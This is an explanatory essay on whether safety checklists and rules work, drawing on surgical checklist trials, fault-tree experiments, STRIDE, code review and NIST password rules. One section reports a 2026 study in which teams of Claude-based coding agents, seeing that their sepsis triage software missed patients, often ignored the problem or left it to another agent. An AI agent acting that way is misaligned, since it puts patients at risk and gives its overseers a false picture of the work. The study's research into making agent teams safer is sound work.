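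The industry replaced them with "symptom-based" procedures, which tell operators how to respond to instrument readings even if nobody knows the cause. A crew that sees low pressure and water close to boiling keeps the injection running and can look for the leak afterwards.

The old rule also responded to a symptom, since operators cut injection when they saw a high water level. But it relied on one reading, which could be high for two opposite reasons. Under the newer procedures, operators must also check that the water is well below its boiling point at the current pressure before they stop injection. Frederick would have had to leave the pumps on under these procedures, because the water was about a minute away from boiling when he cut the flow.

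Writing such procedures took a good deal of analysis. In its action plan after the accident, the NRC called for new studies of how plants behave when things go wrong. The agency also ran its own calculations to check the methods reactor manufacturers were using to develop their emergency procedures.

Operators also got a short list of *critical safety functions*, the things a plant must keep doing to protect the core and the public. samsinn-wikis' *Operating experience*, an anonymous training page, identifies the lack of direct monitoring of these functions as one of the main lessons of Three Mile Island. The version for reactors made by Westinghouse has six, in order of priority:

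1. **Subcriticality:** has the chain reaction stopped?
2. **Core cooling:** is the core cool enough?
3. **Heat sink:** can the steam generators carry the heat away?
4. **Integrity:** is the reactor vessel safe from cracking under pressure as it cools?
5. **Containment:** is the building keeping radioactive material in?
6. **Inventory:** does the reactor loop hold the right amount of water?

A pressurizer that is too full comes under the sixth. Operators still have to deal with it, because going solid is dangerous, but an overheating core comes first. In 1979 the crew had a rule against overfilling the pressurizer but no equally simple rule that cooling the core took priority over it.

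The list is nearly as easy to remember as the old rule and much harder to satisfy by accident, because each question is about something the plant needs rather than about one gauge. It still depends on working instruments. In 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima, Japan, cut power to most of the control-room instruments for two of the reactors, and for hours the operators could not reliably tell whether water covered the fuel.

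## The surgical safety checklist

The six safety functions matter most when something in a reactor has already gone wrong. Surgical teams use their checklist at every operation, and usually find nothing wrong. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched the list in June 2008, after developing it with a Harvard research team led by the surgeon Atul Gawande. It has 19 items, which the staff confirm aloud at three pauses:

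| Pause | When | Some of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before the anaesthetic | The patient has confirmed their identity, the procedure and their consent. Everyone knows about any allergy. The pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working |
| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone has given their name and role. The team agrees on the patient, the site and the procedure. The patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the likely blood loss |
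| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | The counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete. Any specimen has the right label. The team discusses concerns about the patient's recovery |

Four countries already had national checklist programmes when the first results appeared in January 2009, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist* reports that a decade after the checklist's launch, hospitals and clinics in 70% of the world's countries said they used it.

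The checklist might prevent harm by catching omissions and by making the team talk. If a nurse asks about antibiotics and nobody has given them, there is still time to give them. An anaesthetist who hears that the surgeon expects heavy bleeding can have blood ready, and a junior nurse who has introduced herself may find it easier to speak up later.

If the list works only by catching omissions, it should help most where staff used to skip the listed steps, and mainly against the harms those steps prevent. If it works by making people talk, it could also help with problems that aren't on it. Either way, it depends on people checking before they answer and on the others listening.

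### Eight hospitals, before and after

The first study covered hospitals in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications fell at every hospital, though the change was statistically significant at only three.

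Results from individual hospitals give some support to each explanation. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96% and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as the omission explanation predicts.

At one of the hospitals in a rich country, staff were already completing all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients, and that figure didn't change. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication could explain the drop, but so could anything else that changed at the hospital during those months.

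Putting a step on the checklist didn't guarantee that staff would do it. The researchers checked whether patients likely to lose a lot of blood had enough intravenous lines before the first cut. The share who did rose from 58% to 63% overall, but it fell at six of the eight hospitals. This group had fewer than 1,000 patients, so some of those falls may be due to chance.

A before-and-after study can show that patients did better, but not that the checklist was the reason. Besides introducing the checklist, the project leaders told each local investigator where the hospital was falling short, trained the staff and visited every site. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that the results didn't depend on whether an observer was in the operating room. That is some evidence against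 this explanation, but a team that knows about a study may be more careful throughout it, even when no one is watching.

The fall in deaths is also based on small numbers, fewer than 60 before the checklist and just over 30 after. The researchers kept the study under a year so that slow improvements in surgery wouldn't distort the results, which meant they couldn't see whether the benefit lasted.

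### A trial with a comparison group

Researchers needed to compare patients treated with the checklist to patients treated at the same time without it, so that they could separate its effect from everything else that was changing. Such comparisons were getting harder to arrange because countries such as the United Kingdom had already made the checklist national policy.

Two Norwegian hospitals tested the checklist in a *stepped-wedge trial*, in which every department eventually starts using it, but at staggered dates and in random order. Departments still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties in 2009 and 2010, starting a new one every three or four weeks. They didn't tell the clinicians which outcomes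 they were measuring.

Complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4%, and the rate was 11.5% in operations where the team completed all three parts of the checklist. Patients also went home almost a day earlier on average. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could easily be chance. Nearly all of the drop in deaths came from the smaller hospital, where the rates imply about a dozen deaths before the checklist and one after.

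This is better evidence than the first study, because a general improvement at the hospitals would have shown up in the waiting departments too. But only five departments took part, so an unusual few months in one or two of them could have shifted the whole result. The mix of patients also changed, with orthopaedic operations rising from 33% of the total before the checklist to 55% after. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and for patients' age and health, and the effect on complications remained.

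*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, also criticizes the main comparison for leaving out the roughly one quarter of operations in which the team hadn't completed the list. The two published rates imply a complication rate of about 15% in that group, higher than when teams completed the list. Teams may be more likely to skip the list when an operation is urgent or going badly, so the difference doesn't by itself show that completing it protects patients.

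Comparing patients by whether their surgical team used the checklist can be misleading. After the checklist became mandatory at a Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by about three-quarters among patients whose team completed it and rose by more than half among those whose team didn't use it at all. Not using the checklist can hardly have made surgery that much deadlier than it was before the checklist was introduced. The patients whose teams didn't use it were probably sicker to begin with.

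The same review describes a trial in India that assigned 700 individual patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications fell, but the total complication rate didn't change significantly. The treating teams knew which group each patient was in and could have carried habits from one group to the other.

### What happened in Ontario

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. This let researchers study what happens when ordinary hospitals adopt one under government pressure. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before they adopted a checklist with about 106,000 afterward.

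Deaths within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more.

A non-significant fall in deaths does not show that the checklist is ineffective, though many people read it that way. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, runs from a 20% drop in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the measured difference was real, it amounts to about 60 fewer deaths in three months. The study does rule out, at least for Ontario as a whole, anything like the near-halving of deaths in the first study.

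Unlike the Norwegian trial, this study covered nearly every hospital in the province, so it wasn't limited to enthusiasts. But it lacked the trial's comparison group, and its complication figures came from administrative records, which miss things that a trained data collector would catch. It also can't show whether the checklist was ineffective or teams didn't use it.

### Why the results differ

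Gawande replied to the Ontario study in a guest post on a health policy blog. Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* summarises three of his objections: the study may have included too few operations, the cases may not have been complex enough, and three months may have been too short.

The first point is partly convincing, since deaths are so rare that even data from 200,000 operations are consistent with a wide range of effects. The second is weaker. Many of the Ontario patients were at low risk, as about 60% went home the same day and a fifth of the operations were on eyes, where there are few deaths to prevent. But deaths didn't fall much among riskier patients either. The death rate in emergency operations went from 4.51% to 4.12%, a change that was also not statistically significant.

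The objection that the follow-up was too short is odd, because Haynes and colleagues, whose study made the checklist famous, began counting outcomes in the first week of use. Urbach and colleagues waited three months after each hospital's start date and then counted for another three, and longer periods gave similar results. Short follow-up can explain the difference between the studies' findings only if Ontario's hospitals took much longer to learn to use the list.

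They may have, because they had less help. Nearly all of them ran some kind of educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training. South Carolina offered its hospitals a voluntary 12-part programme, which *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes as an attempt to change how surgical teams behave. Infection Control Today's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop* reports that deaths after surgery fell, and quotes Gawande's warning that checklists won't save lives if teams "treat them as just ticking a box". Hospitals that volunteer are probably keener on safety than the rest, though. Surgical deaths also fell in Scotland over several years, but Infection Control Today's *Post surgical hospital deaths decline* notes that hospitals there introduced other safety measures alongside the checklist.

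The first study and the Ontario study also disagree less than their headline results suggest. Much of the fall in deaths in the first study came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in rich countries it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that was not statistically significant. Based on those four hospitals alone, one would have expected a modest benefit in Canada, if any.

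### Ticked boxes and real checks

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from summer 2010. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient safety expert who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

Interviews with staff suggest he was right to be suspicious. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently. Several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. One surgeon said nurses had a reason to do this, because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Others described colleagues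 rolling their eyes or "just going through the motions".

The researchers had invited more than 900 people, so those who agreed to talk may have had stronger complaints than most. But Gagliardi and colleagues also point to several earlier studies in which recorded use was much higher than observed use. In Colorado, hospitals described the checklist as standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested otherwise. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) then reported on 854 operations that trained staff watched at ten hospitals. Compliance fell short and varied between specialties. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found that teams at a children's hospital often missed individual items, and attributed this to the way the hospital had introduced the list.

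The most useful comparison comes from Auckland. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, watched 100 operations at a hospital from the original WHO study and 100 at a neighbour that had introduced the list by itself:

| Pause | Done at the original study hospital | Done at the neighbouring hospital |
|---|---|---|
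| Sign in | 96% | 31% |
| Time out | 99% | 48% |
| Sign out | 22% | 9% |

Ontario's results would be easier to understand if surgical teams there often failed to use the checklist properly. Suppose proper use prevents 20% of deaths and teams use the checklist properly in half of operations. Deaths among all patients would then fall by 10%, close to the 9% drop in the odds of death that Urbach and colleagues measured. Nobody observed enough operations in Ontario to know whether this happened.

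At the neighbouring hospital, anaesthetists, surgeons and nurses shared the job of leading the checklist, whereas nurses always led it at the study hospital. When the neighbouring hospital's staff did stop for a sign in or time out, more of the people in the room joined in. So a hospital can score almost 100% for doing the checks and still have a surgeon who isn't listening, and a manager who looks only at the forms won't know. Similarly, a log of approved AI commands doesn't show whether the person who approved them read them carefully.

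Periop Leader summarises a study that tried to measure the difference between going through checklist items and completing them purposefully. In 591 operations, teams went through about 96% of the items whether or not the operation later ran into a delay. They purposefully completed 77% of the items in delayed operations and 81% in the others. The gap is small but in the expected direction, since half the delays came from missing equipment and the time out includes a question about equipment.

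Recent research still largely examines whether teams use the list at all. *Beyond compliance* (2025), a systematic review of 13 observational studies with 17,867 participants, examines how completely teams carry it out and what gets in the way, rather than whether it prevents deaths. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026), an audit of a neurosurgery centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the form for 38% of emergency operations. Mistakes are easiest to make in emergencies, when it is also hardest to fit in a pause. A manager can at least see from a blank form that something is wrong, but can't see that from a falsely completed one.

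Some hospitals no longer rely on the forms. At a university hospital in Graz, Austria, independent observers followed teams through all three pauses. After each day of audits, the hospital got a report with suggested improvements (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist*, 2018).

### Did the list create blind spots?

Some doctors worry that completing a checklist gives a team a false sense of security, which could create blind spots. None of the studies described here tested for such blind spots. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review, found little research even on how teams carry out the list.

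The trials give some indirect evidence on whether the checklist makes teams miss problems it doesn't list. Deaths and complications include harm from every cause, so total harm should have risen if teams had become much worse at noticing unlisted problems. It fell in Norway and the original eight hospitals, and barely changed in Ontario. A large blind spot therefore seems unlikely, but a larger benefit could be hiding a small one. In Ontario, a small blind spot could even have cancelled out a small benefit.

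In Ontario, recorded cases of deep-vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, rose from 0.03% to 0.07% of patients. The WHO list has no item about clots, but that may not explain the rise, because most of Ontario's hospitals used a Canadian version of the list. They may also have begun recording clots more carefully. In Norway, blockages from clots and other causes became rarer, if anything.

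The list's design may also protect against blind spots. Several items are open questions, such as whether the anaesthetist has any concerns about this patient. To answer them seriously, the team has to think about dangers the list doesn't name. A team that says "no concerns" out of habit loses this protection, but may be no worse off than a team without a list.

The list also doesn't catch every error of the kinds it names. According to an analysis cited in *Safer and faster*, a study of a checklist for dental implants, a checklist could have prevented 21.1% of wrong-side errors. The WHO list includes a check of the surgical site at each of its first two pauses, so a team could reasonably feel sure of the site by the time surgery begins. It is unknown whether that confidence makes anyone less likely to notice a mistake in the original booking.

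There is good evidence that teams often perform the checklist without paying attention, but no direct evidence that it makes them overlook problems that aren't on it. Researchers couldn't ethically plant an unlisted problem during surgery on a real patient, but they could plant one in the simulated operating rooms that hospitals already have and compare how often teams with and without the checklist notice it.

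## Experiments on what lists make people miss

Psychologists can shorten a list on purpose and see whether anyone notices what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein did this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), using a fault tree for a car that won't start. A *fault tree* is a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of technologies such as nuclear power, which have had few accidents to count.

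The full tree had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. These were divided into more specific causes, such as lights left on or corroded terminals. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems".

One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. All three groups estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities".

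A student who blames the ignition for 14 failures in 100, but finds no ignition branch, should add those 14 to "all other problems". Most of the missing share never got there:

| Group | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", shortened tree | What it should have become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
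| Professional mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds up what people with the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "other". It tests the estimates for consistency, since nobody checked them against real breakdowns. Students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. For example, when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

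*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems slightly unfair, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students with the same shortened tree moved only 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the difference may be due to chance.

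In a second study, people given a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. A short list can therefore make the total danger seem smaller, as well as the part it leaves out.

Real safety analyses have gaps too. At Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. A fault tree that treated the five systems as independent would have had no branch for that fire.

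### Why the missing share doesn't move

The original explanation was *availability*, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. A driver who sees "battery" on a list thinks of flat batteries at once, but has to think of a faulty starter motor unprompted if it isn't listed.

People may instead have thought of the missing causes but filed them elsewhere, for instance by putting a loose starter cable under "battery" because there was no branch for the starting system. Or they may have trusted the researchers to include everything important. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested these explanations separately. They concluded that availability was a broad problem, that ambiguous categories added to it, and that trust in the tree explained none of the effect.

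*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes instead that people start by giving every category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Each category would start at about 14% in the full tree, which has seven categories, and at 25% in a shortened tree with four. On this account, shortening the tree is enough to raise the starting share for "other" by about three-quarters.

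The first group of students, whose figure rose from 7.8% to 14.0%, fits this almost exactly. The other students and the mechanics raised theirs by more, which makes sense if they also adjusted somewhat for what was missing. The 2005 paper reports that the bias shrinks as people learn more about the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis still show it.

If this account is right, even a complete list can distort judgement. Splitting "battery" into "flat battery" and "corroded terminals" would make battery trouble seem more common. If a company lists nine kinds of cyberattack but gives staff mistakes a single line, its managers may underrate the mistakes.

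The fault-tree experiment is only indirect evidence about safety lists, because participants didn't have to find a fault. A mechanic who underestimates the "other" category may still check the ignition when a real car won't start. Every participant also had a tree, so the experiment can't show whether a shortened tree is worse than no tree.

Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the list made people miss a danger or they would have missed it anyway. A list that creates blind spots may still be worth having, as the break-even calculation for the invented reviewer showed.

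Partial protection can increase overall losses. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which stop most floods but encourage people to build on the flood plain. Floods became rarer, but each one did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. Some of that loss comes from the additional buildings, which people presumably found useful in the years without floods.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

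*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. Each radiologist looked at five scans, which contained 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules each. In the last scan, the researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images.

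Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report the gorilla. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 looked straight at it.

Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something obvious while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, people counted passes in a film of a basketball game, and many didn't see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. The gorilla shown to the radiologists was dark, whereas nodules look bright on a lung scan, so someone searching for bright spots had little reason to attend to it.

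Expertise seems to help a little. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that none of the novices who searched the same scans saw the gorilla, and that skilled basketball players were more likely than beginners to see the one in the film. But the paper argues that expertise can also make people more likely to miss the unexpected.

Gorillas are a harsh test in one respect, because no radiologist trains to find them. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists train to find medical problems other than the one they are looking for, and may have search strategies for them. A fairer test would use an unexpected finding that matters to the patient. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology papers on this kind of blindness, some of which used findings such as a large breast mass.

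The review also describes how radiologists who notice one abnormality can become less likely to notice others in the same image. Someone working through a safety list might likewise relax after finding one of the listed problems, although having many items left to check could have the opposite effect.

The study shows that a person can look directly at something strange and not report it. All 24 radiologists were searching for nodules, so we can't tell how many would have seen the gorilla if nobody had told them what to look for.

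### STRIDE, a mnemonic for security threats

Microsoft's STRIDE gives software engineers six kinds of threat to consider, one for each letter. The examples here imagine an online newspaper:

| Letter | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Spoofing: posing as another user or program | Someone logs in as an editor |
| T | Tampering: changing data or software without permission | An intruder rewrites a published article |
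| R | Repudiation: being able to deny an action | An advertiser denies having ordered an ad |
| I | Information disclosure: seeing private data | A stranger reads subscribers' addresses |
| D | Denial of service: making a system unavailable | An attacker floods the site with requests |
| E | Elevation of privilege: gaining powers meant for others | A subscriber gets the power to publish |

Using STRIDE takes more than remembering the letters. Engineers first draw a diagram of how data moves between users, programs and databases, then match each part to the letters that apply to it. For example, a subscriber is open to spoofing and repudiation, while a running program is open to all six threats. For each match, the engineers work through a tree of more specific threats from a catalogue of 12 trees. Ten programs alone produce 60 matches.

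Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science using STRIDE on a real design for a newspaper's digital publishing system. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams from about 50 pages of documentation. Another 16 later analysed a similar system that already had some security controls. The researchers concluded that STRIDE isn't difficult to learn but takes a lot of time and leaves many threats undetected.

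The mnemonic probably covers most of the threats the teams missed, because nearly anything an attacker might do to a newspaper's computers fits one of its six letters. The break-even calculation assumed that a reviewer finds 95% of the dangers her rule names. That rate may be reasonable for "Is the generator indoors?", but it looks far too high for a category as broad as "tampering".

The students were beginners and worked without software support, so professionals might do better. More importantly, no group analysed the system without STRIDE, so even if the students missed many threats, they may have found more than they would have without it. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeats an experiment that compares two versions of the method. Its results can help a company choose a version, but not decide whether to use STRIDE at all.

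The order of the analysis may affect what people find. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two threat-analysis techniques in an industrial case study. Participants using the "risk-first" technique found twice as many high-priority threats and worked out the attacks in detail. Those using the "risk-last" technique found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. The researchers found no difference in productivity, so some of the extra high-priority threats may reflect the extra time spent on the risk-first technique. Still, a team that finds fewer threats can do more good if they are the serious ones.

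### Asking developers to look for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 software developers, including some who had no list, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws. When a certain database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

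The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One group got no special instructions. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two got the same instructions as the second group plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or one with seven questions tailored to this code. Both checklists had items that pointed to each flaw.

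| Instructions | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with seven questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The published table gives 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 developers is 68%.)

The plain request made a large difference. Braz and colleagues write that developers who got any of the three security instructions were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Those developers found 54% of the flaws they could have found, about four and a half times the 12% found by the others.

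Braz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that suggests the same is true of writing code. Naiakshina and colleagues gave 40 students a programming task that involved storing passwords. None of the 20 students whose instructions left out security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 whose instructions mentioned it achieved some level of security.

The checklists did not help significantly more than the plain request, but the groups were too small to rule out a benefit. The share of developers who found the MD5 flaw was seven percentage points higher with the tailored list, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the true effect could be a substantial gain or a moderate loss.

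Developers' comments help explain the result. Some said a question had made them reread code they had skimmed. Others read the question about weak encryption and still approved MD5 because they didn't know it was weak. A few ignored the list or looked at it only after finishing the review. Thirty-two of the 76 developers who had a checklist found it helpful, and ten said they would have found the flaws anyway.

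A list can point to the right line of code, but the reader still has to recognise what is wrong with it. A developer working alone also has nobody to ask, whereas the surgical checklist in the hospital trials was partly a way to get the team to talk.

Braz and colleagues summarise older studies of checklists, which had mixed results. In one, undergraduates who used a checklist found more problems than those who read as they pleased, and raised half as many false alarms. Another experiment with students found no significant difference in efficiency, and two studies of people checking written software requirements found no significant difference in the number of defects they caught.

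These results don't show whether the security checklists created blind spots, because both planted flaws were on both lists. The researchers had also removed other defects from the code so that they wouldn't confuse the results, so the study couldn't test whether developers who concentrated on security would overlook an ordinary bug, such as a form that rejects valid email addresses.

A follow-up could plant a flaw that isn't on the checklist and compare developers who have the checklist with those who have only the plain request. If 50% of developers find the flaw without the checklist and 35% find it with one, researchers would need about 170 developers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Braz and colleagues got 150 usable results from the 522 people who opened their experiment. At that rate, nearly 1,200 people would need to open the follow-up.

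### A safety document for teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether written safety guidance makes teams of AI agents safer. The agent managing the project wrote a description of what the finished system had to do to be safe, rather than a checklist, and then shared it with the agents writing the code.

One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that a missed case is fatal and asked to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients,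 which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

A single agent usually chose more safely than a team of nine, which had a manager and eight coders who each built one part of the software. Across five of Anthropic's Claude models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for software built by a single agent than for software built by a team. The researchers attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they saw that it was missing patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to another agent.

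The safety document raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, although its effect varied by model. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share by 26 points, and doing both raised it by 32.

The document and the safety lead appear to have worked in different ways. Teams with a lead were more likely to test the finished program on patient data and discover that it missed cases. The document didn't change how often agents did either. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the coders more cautious when writing their own parts.

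A program that treats everybody catches every case, so caution alone is enough to raise this score. The 15 points are evidence that writing down the safety goal can change what agents choose, which is valuable when the choice is between money and lives, but they aren't evidence that the document helped agents find problems, which is what people usually want from a checklist.

Adding reviewers to the team didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. This is surprising because asking people to look for security flaws had a large effect in the code-review experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that a developer reviewing alone can't leave the job to a colleague, and a named safety lead is in a similar position.

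The results were less clear on a second task involving a program that recommends news articles. The document and the lead together again worked best, but neither helped consistently on its own, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. All the agents ran on Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

AI agents would make it much easier to test for blind spots. The researchers typically ran each combination of model and team about 30 times. Someone testing an AI code reviewer could plant a flaw that the checklist leaves out, then run hundreds of reviews with the checklist and hundreds without it. The results would apply only to the models tested, and would be weak evidence about whether the same checklist distracts a human reviewer.

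## Password rules and their withdrawal

For many years, office workers had to mix capital letters, digits and symbols in their passwords and choose a new password every 90 days. NIST, the US standards agency that helped to popularise these rules, now rejects both. Researchers exposed the rules' weaknesses by studying real passwords, whereas the rule about the pressurizer was corrected only after an accident.

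News reports trace the rule to Bill Burr, a former NIST manager. Reilly's *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (2017) quotes Burr telling the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong* adds that Burr had looked for data to base his advice on, found none, and was under pressure to finish.

### The 2004 appendix

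The advice that Burr and his co-authors published was more careful than the rule people remember. It is in Appendix A of NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, which NIST published in June 2004, though news reports usually date it to 2003. The appendix gives two worked examples, in which people change their passwords every two years and every ten years. It doesn't tell anyone to change them every 90 days.

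Regular password changes were already an old custom, and the US Department of Defense had issued a guideline on managing passwords in 1985. Many administrators later settled on a change every 90 days, which they thought was too short for an attacker to crack a password but long enough for users to tolerate.

The appendix supported mixing character types, but with several warnings. It stated that "we do not have much data" on the passwords people choose. Its estimates came from experiments in which people guessed the next letter of ordinary English text, and it called the result "a very rough rule of thumb". It assumed that requiring capitals and symbols would make a password about 64 times as hard to guess.

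They also predicted that people would get around such a rule by putting a capital letter at the start, a symbol at the end, or "$" in place of "s". They warned that requiring random-looking passwords would backfire, because people would write them down and stick them to their monitors. The January 2004 public draft, Burr, Polk and Dodson's *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication*, contains the same warnings.

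Even by the guideline's own arithmetic, frequent password changes did little good. In one example, a system locks an account for 24 hours after six wrong guesses, which limits an attacker to 2,190 guesses a year. By the guideline's estimate, an eight-character password that met its rules could safely withstand about 65,000 guesses, so a user could keep the same password for almost 30 years.

The rule spread without these qualifications. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) presented the rough estimates under a headline saying that NIST "has some formulas". According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Slashdot's *The Man Who Wrote the Password Rules Regrets Doing So*, federal agencies, universities and large companies used the document as their main guide to password rules.

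Many organisations also overlooked a better idea in the appendix, which was to reject any password on a list of at least 50,000 common ones. In 2021 Lee and colleagues examined 120 of the most popular websites and found that 45% required particular types of character, but 60% did nothing to stop people choosing the most common passwords (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, 2023).

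### Random strings and real passwords

A standard keyboard has 94 printable characters, not counting the space, so a computer that picks eight at random can produce 94⁸, or about 6.1 quadrillion, passwords. This is the reasoning behind mixing character types, and it is correct for random passwords.

But people usually start with a word. Suppose someone takes a six-letter word, capitalises the first letter, and adds a digit and then a symbol. If the attacker's dictionary has 50,000 words (a generous number for six-letter words), there are

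50,000 words × 10 digits × 32 symbols = 16 million passwords

The capital letter adds no security because the attacker knows where it will be. The password meets the rule, but there are about 380 million times as many random passwords of the same length as there are passwords that follow this pattern.

How much this matters depends on how the attacker guesses. On a login page, the site can limit the number of attempts. But sites normally store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, and a thief who steals the hashes can test guesses on his own computer without any limit. The last column assumes that he can test ten billion a second, which is realistic if the site used a fast scrambling method:

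| Password | Possibilities | Time to try them all at six a day | Time to try them all with a stolen hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain word | 50,000 | 23 years | Far less than a second |
| Word with a capital, digit and symbol | 16 million | 7,300 years | About 0.002 seconds |
| Eight random characters | 6.1 quadrillion | Nearly 3 trillion years | About a week |

A limit on guesses protects even a plain word fairly well, unless the word is one of the first the attacker tries. An attacker who has stolen the hash can guess a word that follows the rule almost immediately. The rule therefore matters mainly when an attacker can try more than a few thousand guesses but fewer than several million.

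Even that benefit assumes that people choose digits and symbols evenly. If most of them add "1" and "!", the attacker can try those endings first and needs only 50,000 guesses again. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* gives the example of someone who wants to use "password" and types "Password1!" when the site requires an uppercase letter, a digit and a symbol.

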